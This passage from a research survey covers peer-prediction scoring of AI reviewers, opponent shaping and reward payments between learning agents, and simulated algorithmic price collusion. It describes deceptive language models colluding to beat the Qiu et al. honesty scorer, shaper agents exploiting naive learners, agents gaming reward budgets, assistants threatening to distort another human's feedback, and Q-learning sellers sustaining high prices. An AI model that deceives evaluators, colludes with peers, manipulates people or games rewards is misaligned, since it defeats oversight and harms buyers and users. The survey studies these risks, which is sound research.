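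Honesty is still an equilibrium because neither copy can gain by misreporting its judgement, but an honest judgement can be wrong. A developer who selected or trained reviewers on these scores would favour two copies of a poor reviewer over two good independent reviewers. Comparing each reviewer only with models from other families should reduce the copies' advantage, but only if those models make different mistakes.

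Irrelevant features are a worse problem, since reviewers who use them need not judge quality. They could call an item good whenever its description has an even number of words. In the example, using any feature found in between 12 and 88 per cent of the items would earn reviewers a higher reward than reviewing honestly. Gao and colleagues give the case of students who grade essays by length or formatting, which they can see at a glance.

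Gao and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the reviewers' reports, and designed without knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, cannot in general prevent reviewers from agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose an irrelevant feature has the same distribution as the reviewers' honest judgements. The rule must then reward reports of either equally. If judging quality takes effort and seeing the feature takes none, every reviewer is better off when they all report the feature. This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh, because the reviewers in their model have no such feature to report.

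Shnayder and colleagues accept that the problem is "seemingly pervasive" but argue that it does no harm if honest reports have a higher expected score than the best possible score from reporting any other feature. With two possible verdicts, the maximum score is 0.5, so reporting a feature present in half the items always does at least as well as reporting honestly.

Reviewers do not always coordinate in this way. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 language models set tasks, answer them and grade each other's answers. The grades agreed well with accuracy on two standard tests, but they also shifted when graders could see who had written an answer, and with the position in which the answer appeared. These shifts are evidence of bias rather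 than coordination, but the subtraction rule would reward two graders for sharing a bias.

### Occasional checks against the truth

A designer who can check some items could pay reviewers for matching a trusted evaluator instead of each other. Gao and colleagues analyse a rule that checks each item with probability *p* and pays a fixed amount for unchecked items. Suppose, in the running example, that the trusted evaluator is also right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, and that judging an item takes a reviewer effort worth 0.02. If the payment on checked items uses the same subtraction, an honest reviewer earns 0.205 on each of them and one who reports the irrelevant feature earns 0. Honest judging is worth the effort if 0.205*p* is at least 0.02, so the designer has to check about 10 per cent of items. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the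 other reviewers do.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer scores for the unchecked items does not reduce the number of checks needed under any of the peer-prediction rules they considered, and can increase it a great deal. With peer scores, honest reviewers in the example earn 0.205 − 0.02 = 0.185 per item, while reviewers who agree on the irrelevant feature earn 0.5 on every unchecked item. Honest reviewers earn more only if 0.5(1 − *p*) is less than 0.185, which requires checks on more than 63 per cent of items.

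Dasgupta and Ghosh are more optimistic about peer scores and consider random checks too wasteful at scale. They prove that under their rule, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium as long as each item has some chance, however small, of getting a report from a trusted reviewer. The system doesn't need to know who the trusted reviewers are. But they again assume that reviewers can't coordinate on irrelevant features, which is doubtful for language models that all read the same text. Checks have a weakness too, because the checker must not share the reviewers' mistakes, which rules out another copy of the same model.

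### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use several models to judge whether another model's answers are correct. The judges come from different base models, which should reduce shared mistakes. For each pair of judges, the system splits the questions into two batches and counts, in each batch, how often the judges gave each combination of verdicts. It then computes for each batch

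(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (only judge 1 "correct" × only judge 2 "correct")

and multiplies the two results to get the payment. Judges adjust their verdicts to earn more, and the answering model learns from their majority vote.

Chen and colleagues state that honesty is a dominant strategy for the judges under mild assumptions. Those assumptions must rule out irrelevant features, because a judge whose peers all report such a feature would get a larger reward by reporting it too. In the running example, this method would reward identical copies about 3.5 times as much as independent reviewers, and reviewers who use the evenly split feature about six times as much. The method also keeps each judge close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting, so it partly assumes the conduct it is meant to encourage. Chen and colleagues report that it improved factual accuracy by over 10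 per cent compared with existing methods, but accuracy alone cannot show how much of that gain came from the rewards and how much from consulting several models.

The subtraction rule can also score documents. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) scores each source by its agreement with other sources on the same claims, minus their agreement across different claims, and includes a source in the summary only if it meets a minimum score.

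Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer to read. The score for the answer it read is

log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer).

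If reading the source doubles the probability of the target, for example, the source scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

In the training experiment, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers made it less accurate. Training it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs, then recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The participants that wrote the answers were four copies of one model, one of them instructed to deceive.

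Small experts also did well at telling honest from deceptive answers. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the source because it cannot work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage to its predictions. They found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

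But the scores were unreliable on single questions. Depending on the pairing of experts and participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 per cent of questions. Average scores by subject correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Most of these tests compared copies of one model that differed only in their instructions, so honest copies might have scored well only because their answers resemble each other. Qiu and colleagues checked this with three different families of models, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and found a similar trend. This suggests that resemblance does not explain the whole result. Shared mistakes are still a problem, because an error that two honest copies both make helps the expert predict one copy's answer from the other's.

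The method was also vulnerable to joint deception. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored better when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems only for a participant that deceives on its own, and leave guarantees against collusion to future research.

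## Simulations of agents that reward or steer one another

In peer prediction, a designer decides what each report earns. Researchers have also built simulations in which the agents themselves influence each other's rewards. Some agents do this through their ordinary moves in a game, which they choose to influence what another agent learns. Others can send rewards directly. Both abilities can help self-interested agents cooperate, but they can also help one agent exploit another.

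### Opponent shaping

Many of these simulations use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. It has the same structure as the earlier example of two sellers, where cooperating corresponds to charging the high price. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Adding 3 to each payoff and multiplying by 5 gives the sellers' payoffs of 10, 5, 15 and 0.

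The players meet repeatedly, and each remembers only the last round. A policy therefore consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policies, and *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) and *V*₂(θ₁, θ₂) for their expected discounted returns. A naive learner treats its opponent's policy as fixed and takes small steps that raise its own return:

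θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁*V*₁ is the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises *V*₁ fastest, and α sets the size of the step.

The method of Foerster and colleagues, called LOLA, takes into account that agent 2 is learning too. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner about to take a step of η∇₂*V*₂, and tries to raise the return it will get after that step:

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂))

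Agent 2's step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence it. For small steps, and after dropping one term for simplicity, the update becomes

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁*V*₁ + αη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

The last term is new. Its factor ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter what agent 2 learns next, and ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from that change in agent 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this term favours rewarding the other player for cooperating. If agent 1 always defects, agent 2 gets −3 a round by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it learns to defect. But if agent 1 plays tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move), agent 2 gets −1 a round by always cooperating and close to −2 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate, which also benefits agent 1. A naive learner ignores this benefit because it arrives only after the opponent has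 changed its strategy.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 they would get by always defecting. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and Foerster and colleagues put the probability that they played tit-for-tat at 81 per cent. The figure for naive learners was 20.8 per cent, but their average reward shows that very few of those pairs cooperated. In the sellers' units, the naive learners earned about 5.1 a round and the LOLA learners about 9.7. The cooperation that counts as success for the two prisoners would be collusion at the buyers' expense if the players were sellers.

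LOLA also worked, less reliably, in a game on a small grid. Each of two agents gets a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour. LOLA normally requires direct access to the opponent's policy. When the agents had to estimate that policy from the opponent's behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent.

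LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in turn. This assumption can push them away from a stable outcome they have already reached.

### Extortion

A LOLA learner paired with a naive one averaged −1.28 a round, and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA learner gained more.

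The split can be much more unequal. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gains from cooperation. Suppose a player earns 5 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Player 1 adopts the following rule:

- after both cooperated, it cooperates with probability 11/13;
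- after it alone cooperated, with probability 1/2;
- after player 2 alone cooperated, with probability 7/26;
- after both defected, it never cooperates.

Over many rounds, player 1's average reward then exceeds 1 by three times as much as player 2's does, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 always defects, both average 1. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds, so player 2 averages 21/11 (about 1.91) and player 1 averages 41/11 (about 3.73). A player 2 that only tries to raise its own reward will learn to cooperate, because 1.91 is better than 1. Holding out for a fairer split would mean giving up reward in the meantime, which a naive learner never does deliberately.

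LOLA's results are milder. Against a naive learner, the LOLA learner gained 0.72 over the −2 of mutual defection, while the naive learner gained 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio alone doesn't show that LOLA had learned an extortionate strategy, but an agent still has a reason to shape opponents that don't shape back. Foerster and colleagues found that switching from naive learning to LOLA paid off against either kind of opponent. Two LOLA learners did best, at −1.04 each. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA scored −1.17 against LOLA, slightly worse than LOLA itself did, so there was no sign of an arms race. They left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more widely instead of taking small steps.

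### Shaping between language models

LOLA does not carry over directly to language models, partly because its last term requires second derivatives, which are hard to estimate for large networks. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) developed ShapeLLM, a method that avoids these derivatives. They trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, to play simple games against each other, one as a naive learner and the other as a shaper.

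Training proceeded in trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its policy after every episode to increase its reward within a single episode. The shaper updated only at the end of a trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. A move that lowered the shaper's reward early could therefore raise its total if it changed what the naive learner did later. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome in the trial, such as how often both players had defected, while the naive learner's prompt described only the game and the last round.

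Garcia Segura and colleagues report that two naive learners settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, while the shaper steered its opponent into outcomes that the shaper could exploit. The shaper did the same in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, and in Chicken, where a player gains by going straight only if the other swerves. In two games that rewarded coordination, shaping raised the players' joint reward.

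This experiment is evidence that language models can shape each other in training, which Hammond and colleagues had not seen when they surveyed the field. But the models answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D", and did not reason in writing or exchange messages. The experiment also gave the shaper a longer memory and horizon than its opponent, so it does not show that language models shape each other when nobody has trained them to.

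### Gifts

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave agents an extra action that sends reward to others. Ten agents gathered apples on a grid, earning a point for each. Apples grew back more slowly where few were left nearby, and not at all once an area was bare, so greedy gathering hurt everyone. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. To give a gift, an agent used a similar beam that split one point equally among the agents within range.

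Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who bears the cost:

- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses the point it gives away.
- Under a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 points per episode at no cost to itself, but cannot keep them.
- Under a replenishable budget, an agent earns one point to give away for every two apples it collects.

Agents without gifts over-harvested from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training, as did agents with either kind of budget. Only agents under the zero-sum rule avoided this, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

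The reason seems to have been the agents' skill at removing one another from the game, and to have had little to do with generosity. During training the agents sometimes acted at random and gave points away by accident. Under the zero-sum rule this lost them points if anyone stood within range, and Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to remove others partly to avoid such losses. By the time apples ran short, they were already good shots and could reduce the number of gatherers to what the apples could support. The gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and tested the agents at different stages of training, those from the zero-sum rule gathered more sustainably for a while, but they too eventually became greedy.

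Gift-giving fell to almost zero under all three rules. The agents could not tell one another apart, so none could repay a generous neighbour or refuse a selfish one, and each did better by keeping its points or spending its time on apples. Hiding identities therefore prevents useful reciprocity as well as targeted retaliation.

Budgets carry a risk of reward gaming that the zero-sum rule does not. Each gift from a budget adds to the total reward, so two agents could earn points by standing together and exchanging gifts while gathering nothing. Lupu and Precup warn that large budgets could draw agents away from the task this way. This did not happen in their experiment, perhaps because an agent gained nothing from giving unless the other gave back.

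### Evaluations from peers

Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, had agents send each other evaluations instead of points. After each step, an agent compares what happened with what it expected:

evaluation = reward + γ × value of the new situation − expected value of its last action

Here γ is the discount factor. The evaluation is positive if things went better than the agent expected. Each agent averages the evaluations it receives, multiplies the average by a weight β and adds the result to its own reward. Sending an evaluation changes only the recipient's reward.

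In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this made cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent did. An agent that defected against a cooperator received about 1.11 instead of 4, because the other agent's disappointment counted against it. If both cooperated, each received about 3.1.

The method also worked in larger games. In one, eight agents in a circle passed gems to their neighbours, which reduced their own reward, until each had its target number. Agents that learned only from their own rewards stopped passing gems once they had enough, which kept gems from reaching their neighbours. Agents with peer evaluations earned more than agents trained by any other method. In a hunting game, at least three agents had to surround their prey, but each was better off saving energy. With peer evaluations, they learned to hunt under reward schemes where independent learners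 mostly stayed still.

For peer evaluation to work, an agent's evaluations have to reflect its original goals. Hostallero and colleagues therefore gave each agent two networks, one that learned from its original reward and produced the evaluations, and another that learned from the adjusted reward and chose actions. When agents had a single network, the evaluations they received biased those they sent, and an early mistake could spread through the group. In one version of the hunting game, the single-network agents went back to saving energy. Agents that shared their immediate rewards instead did badly in the gem game, because they gave too much weight to the loss from passing a gem and too little to its later benefit.

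The agents also could not lie, because a fixed formula determined each evaluation. Suppose agent B could choose its evaluations freely and ignored those it received. In the same prisoner's dilemma, with β equal to 1, B could always defect and send A +2 whenever A cooperated. A would get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it would learn to cooperate, and B would earn 4 a round, with nothing deducted for the evaluations it sent. As with the peer scores in the previous section, such evaluations are informative only if something makes the sender report honestly.

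### Learned payments

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) combined payments with opponent shaping. They argue that an ordinary reinforcement learner will struggle to learn when to pay. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, by which time the payer has no way to connect the two. Their method, called LIO, gives each agent a separate network that decides how much to pay the others for each action. Training repeats four steps:

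1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more from the game and from payments combined.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to raise its own reward from the game in that second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

For the last step, the agent calculates how the rewards it gave affected the other agents' updates, much as a LOLA learner does for its actions. The penalty for giving rewards equals the total amount given times a coefficient.

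Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game where one agent can leave through a door and earn 10, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners never solved it, because neither would pull the lever. Adding a simple "give reward" action helped in some runs but not others. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, with one agent pulling the lever and the other rewarding it for doing so. In Cleanup, a larger grid game where apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, one agent learned to clean while the other gathered nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

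The method was sensitive to the penalty for giving rewards. If the coefficient was too high, rewards fell to zero before the agents could learn what they were for, and with no penalty an agent could give rewards wastefully. An agent could also come to reward work that had not been done. Yang and colleagues tested the apple gatherer in Cleanup with two scripted partners, one that cleared waste and another that fired its cleaning beam and missed. At several earlier stages of training, the gatherer gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner by then cleaned so reliably that it no longer saw any. A partner that discovered this could have earned rewards without cleaning anything, which would be reward gaming. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents which keep experimenting help prevent the problem,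 since their occasional mistakes show the rewarding agent what it should not reward.

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof leaves out the penalty for giving rewards, and the corresponding experiment set it to zero. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating but defected itself. The two agents' joint reward from the game was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

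### When the payer keeps most of the gain

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which only B can make payments, shows why this can happen. B defects in every round but pays A 1.1 whenever A cooperates. A earns 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. B keeps 5 − 1.1 = 3.9.

| Arrangement | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
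| A cooperates, B defects and pays 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 5 |
| A still cooperates, B defects and stops paying | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The deal makes both agents better off than mutual defection would. Compared with mutual cooperation, A loses 1.9 and B gains 0.9, for a combined loss of 1. B has no reason to switch to mutual cooperation, and A cannot offer B anything to do so. If each agent could commit to paying the other 2.1 for cooperating, each would do better by cooperating whatever the other did. With both cooperating, the payments would cancel out and each would earn 3.

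B could do better still by ending its payments once A has learned to cooperate. A would then earn nothing until it learned to defect again. Chelărescu's (2021) master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern with LIO agents. It measures exploitation as how far an agent's total reward, including payments, falls below what it would earn if the agents learned independently without payments. By this measure, A is exploited in the third row of the table, where it earns 0, but not in the second, where it earns slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If the baseline were mutual cooperation instead, both cases would count as exploitation.

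Chelărescu used the lever-and-door game but cut the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they were and earned 0. Two LIO agents learned to use the lever and the door, but the agent at the door stopped rewarding the other agent, which kept pulling the lever at a loss.

As a remedy, Chelărescu let agents reject payments. A rejected payment had no effect on the recipient but still cost the sender. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, as both agents went back to staying put. The test was demanding because pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1 and the door gives a reward of 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves neither agent worse off. With the original reward of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would work, and agents might find one more easily. Chelărescu suggested that recipients could instead learn which payments to accept by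 predicting how each would change their own behaviour, as LIO agents do when they decide what to pay.

In Cleanup, the gatherer lost by paying the cleaner. The cleaner ended up with about 100 points and the gatherer with −60, while independent learners earned about 5 each. Together the pair earned 40 points instead of 10. When the gatherer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. The charge for paying may explain much of the gatherer's loss. Chelărescu kept LIO's default settings, and Yang and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.0001 for this charge in Cleanup. If that was the default, the gatherer's learning rule counted a point paid as only a ten-thousandth of a point earned, while Chelărescu's totals subtracted it in full. Allowing recipients to reject payments would not help a payer that spends too much.

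### Distorting what a peer learns about its human

The agents described so far know their own rewards. An AI assistant may instead have to work out what its human wants from what the human says and does. Another agent can then influence the assistant by manipulating its human, as Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. They analyse the incentive in a hypothetical game, without training any agents.

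In the game, two humans each have an assistant that makes vaccines of two types. A human who gives weight θ to type one and 1 − θ to type two values *N*₁ doses of one and *N*₂ of the other at

θ*N*₁ + (1 − θ)*N*₂.

Each human says which type of vaccine they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human gives the answer that assistant wants. If the threat works, the second assistant learns the wrong goal and pursues it faithfully, harming its own human without doing anything dishonest.

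Ward and colleagues propose that assistants assume all humans want similar things. The other human's honest answer is then useful evidence about what an assistant's own human wants, and a threat would destroy that evidence. In the game, making 50 doses of each type is worth 50 to any human. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ, where θ is the human's weight on type one, so it is better only if θ is above 5/9. Suppose the assistant's own human prefers type one and the other human prefers type two. If their weights on type one differ by less than 1/18, both weights must be within 1/18 of a half, so neither human's weight on their preferred type exceeds 5/9. The assistant should therefore make 50 of each, but it can work this out only if the other human has answered freely.

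Ward and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the remedy. The assumption may be false, and even if it holds, controlling the other human may be worth more than learning from them. An assistant also has less to learn as it becomes more certain of its own human's wishes. A reader of an online summary of *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* objected that the protection is therefore temporary at best. Another pointed out that with many humans, an assistant could learn enough from some and then manipulate the rest.

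The summary also includes a theorem about a manipulator that can make people behave in any way it likes and has no preference about which person behaves in which way. An observer can then learn nothing about a person's wishes from their behaviour. Even if no manipulation takes place, honest behaviour is harder to interpret when the observer cannot rule manipulation out.

### What decides between cooperation and exploitation

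The most consistent finding is that exploitation occurs when one agent can influence the other's learning but the other cannot do the same. LOLA, LIO and ShapeLLM all exploited naive learners, while pairs of LOLA or LIO agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Giving both agents the same learning method does not always prevent exploitation, however. Chelărescu's agents both used LIO, but one still ended up working for no reward because only one of them could leave by the door and the other had stopped adapting.

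The effect of deducting rewards from the giver is less clear. Without a deduction, an agent can steer others and keep all of its own reward, and in the work of Hostallero and colleagues only a fixed formula kept the agents' evaluations honest. If the deduction is large, the giver has a reason to stop as soon as the recipient has learned what the giver wanted to teach. A recipient is safer if it keeps experimenting, so that it notices when the rewards end. Deducting the full amount should prevent the kind of excessive giving seen in Cleanup, although Yang and colleagues found that too large a deduction stops agents from learning to give rewards at all.

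Budgets have had little testing. Lupu and Precup found no benefit from them, and a spending cap would have protected A in the payment example only if it were below 1. Their comparison is also the only one of these experiments that changed who bears the cost while keeping the rest of the game the same. Even there, the zero-sum rule's advantage seems to have depended on gifts and shots happening to have the same range.

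These games had at most ten agents, short lists of possible actions, and rewards that the researchers could calculate exactly. They can show that a mechanism for exploitation exists, but not how often it would arise among agents that write code or negotiate in words. The researchers also measured success by the agents' own rewards, so the games had no customers who could lose when the agents learned to cooperate.

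## Simulations of pricing agents

Unlike the games in the previous section, simulated markets have customers, who pay more or go without when sellers keep prices high. Economists first simulated these markets with sellers that used Q-learning, the table-based method from the section on repeated games, and later with language models.

### Q-learning in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up a market that many later researchers copied. Two sellers offer similar products, which cost 1 each to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, seller 1 sells

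*q*₁ = *v*₁ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + 1), where *v*ᵢ = exp(4 × (2 − *p*ᵢ)).

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34 on each. If both sellers charge 1.93 and one cuts its price to 1.70, its profit for that round rises to about 0.41.

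Each seller can choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it remembers only the two prices of the last round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Its table has a row for each situation and a column for each price, or 3,375 entries in all, and each entry estimates the discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. In every round the seller takes four steps:

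1. It finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. With probability ε it picks a price at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry in the row.
3. It observes its profit and its rival's price, which together with its own price determines the next row.
4. It updates the entry it has just used by the rule given earlier, moving it a fraction α of the way towards the profit plus δ times the highest entry in the next row.

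In the main experiment the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. Suppose a seller cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.70, the entry for that choice is 6.20, and the highest entry in the next row is 6.00. The new entry is

0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 6.00) ≈ 6.19.

The estimate falls because the price cut led to a worse situation, even though it was profitable in that round. A seller can learn in this way that price cuts have bad consequences without having a model of its rival.

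The probability of a random price starts at 1 and shrinks over time according to ε = exp(−β*t*). With the main experiment's β of 0.000004, it is still about 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds but only 2 per cent after a million. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the profit gain:

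(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 per cent if they earn as much as a monopolist. It averaged 85 per cent in the main experiment and ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. The sellers exchanged no messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

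### Forcing one seller to undercut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether high prices simply meant that the sellers had failed to learn. Once prices had settled, they made one seller cut its price for a single round to whatever would earn it the most in that round. Both sellers then followed their learned policies. The rival usually cut its own price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both sellers were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

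Other results seemed to support the idea that punishment kept prices high. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and rounding prices to the grid could account for about 12 percentage points of that. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also gained little. Across settings, profits tended to be higher where sellers responded more harshly to the forced price cut. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude in Harrington's sense, using a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes low ones.

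### Freezing the policies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, each trained for two million rounds. They then switched off learning and exploration, so each seller followed a fixed policy. They measured collusion with a price index that runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, and the average was 0.67. If both sellers charge the same price, this corresponds to a profit gain of about 86 per cent, almost the same as in the original experiment.

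The forced-undercut test also gave the same result as before. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier prices, or to the same cycle of prices, in 1,006. Several further tests cast doubt on whether the rival's price cut was a punishment.

In one simulation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and the pair's prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same market. It is odd for a cartel to punish a member for charging more, but the result doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule of punishing every departure, up or down, could still deter price cuts.

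The return to high prices is also weak evidence. With both policies fixed, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of sellers, all 225 starting price pairs eventually led to the same long-run prices, so the sellers would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same property in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it to show that the sellers could restart cooperation. But even sellers using tables of random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials. Training raised this to 99 per cent and shortened the return from 14 rounds to about 5.

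Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained seller with a scripted rival that played grim trigger and began at a high price. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut the rival within four rounds, which triggered permanent punishment. No seller had met such a rival in training, so this shows only that the sellers had not learned a general rule for avoiding punishment. The researchers could write working punishment rules into the table by hand, so the table itself was not the limitation.

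### Changing partners

A seller that had learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to collude with a seller from another training run. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tried 2,000 such pairings with the policies still frozen. The index fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134.

Sellers from different pairs did no better with each other when their original pairs had settled on the same price, at 0.138. The result therefore can't be explained just by sellers who had learned to punish cheating, were used to different prices, and mistook each other's normal price for cheating. The high price depended on how the original partners responded to each other's prices, and those responses did not carry over to new partners.

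Calvano and colleagues had also paired sellers with new partners, but let them keep learning. The profit gain first fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Sellers that have stopped learning cannot recover in this way, so the newer test isolates what each seller had learned before it entered the new market.

### Whether undercutting would have paid

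Freezing one seller's policy allows researchers to calculate the other seller's best reply exactly, including long sequences of price changes that allow for the rival's reactions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a single round of undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in the original experiment. But the best possible policy would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its policy.

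This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that in about half the sessions each seller was already playing a best reply to the other, at least in the situations that arose. On average, sellers in that experiment lost only 0.2 per cent by not choosing better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this calculation considered one price change at a time and assumed that the seller then returned to its learned policy. If so, both findings can be true. But Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation as finding the best reply to the rival's policy, which would normally include longer plans.

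Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the best policy gained 10.4 per cent instead of 17.5. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but four of the five sellers tested still undercut the grim-trigger rival, and single-round price cuts remained unprofitable in all five pairs.

The audit undermines the inference from the forced-undercut test to a learned punishment scheme, but it doesn't dispute that prices are high or that buyers pay more as a result. The rival's response does discourage a single price cut, but prices stay high mainly because the sellers never try the longer deviations that would be profitable. The sellers still aren't acting independently, since each one's high price depends on its partner's policy. Their behavior meets the broader definition of collusion that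 Bichler and colleagues use, but not Harrington's.

The audit also complicates a suggestion by Calvano and colleagues that competition authorities could obtain firms' pricing algorithms and test them. An authority that tested one firm's algorithm against a standard opponent might see nothing unusual, so it would need to test the algorithms that had learned together against each other.

### Conditions that weaken collusion

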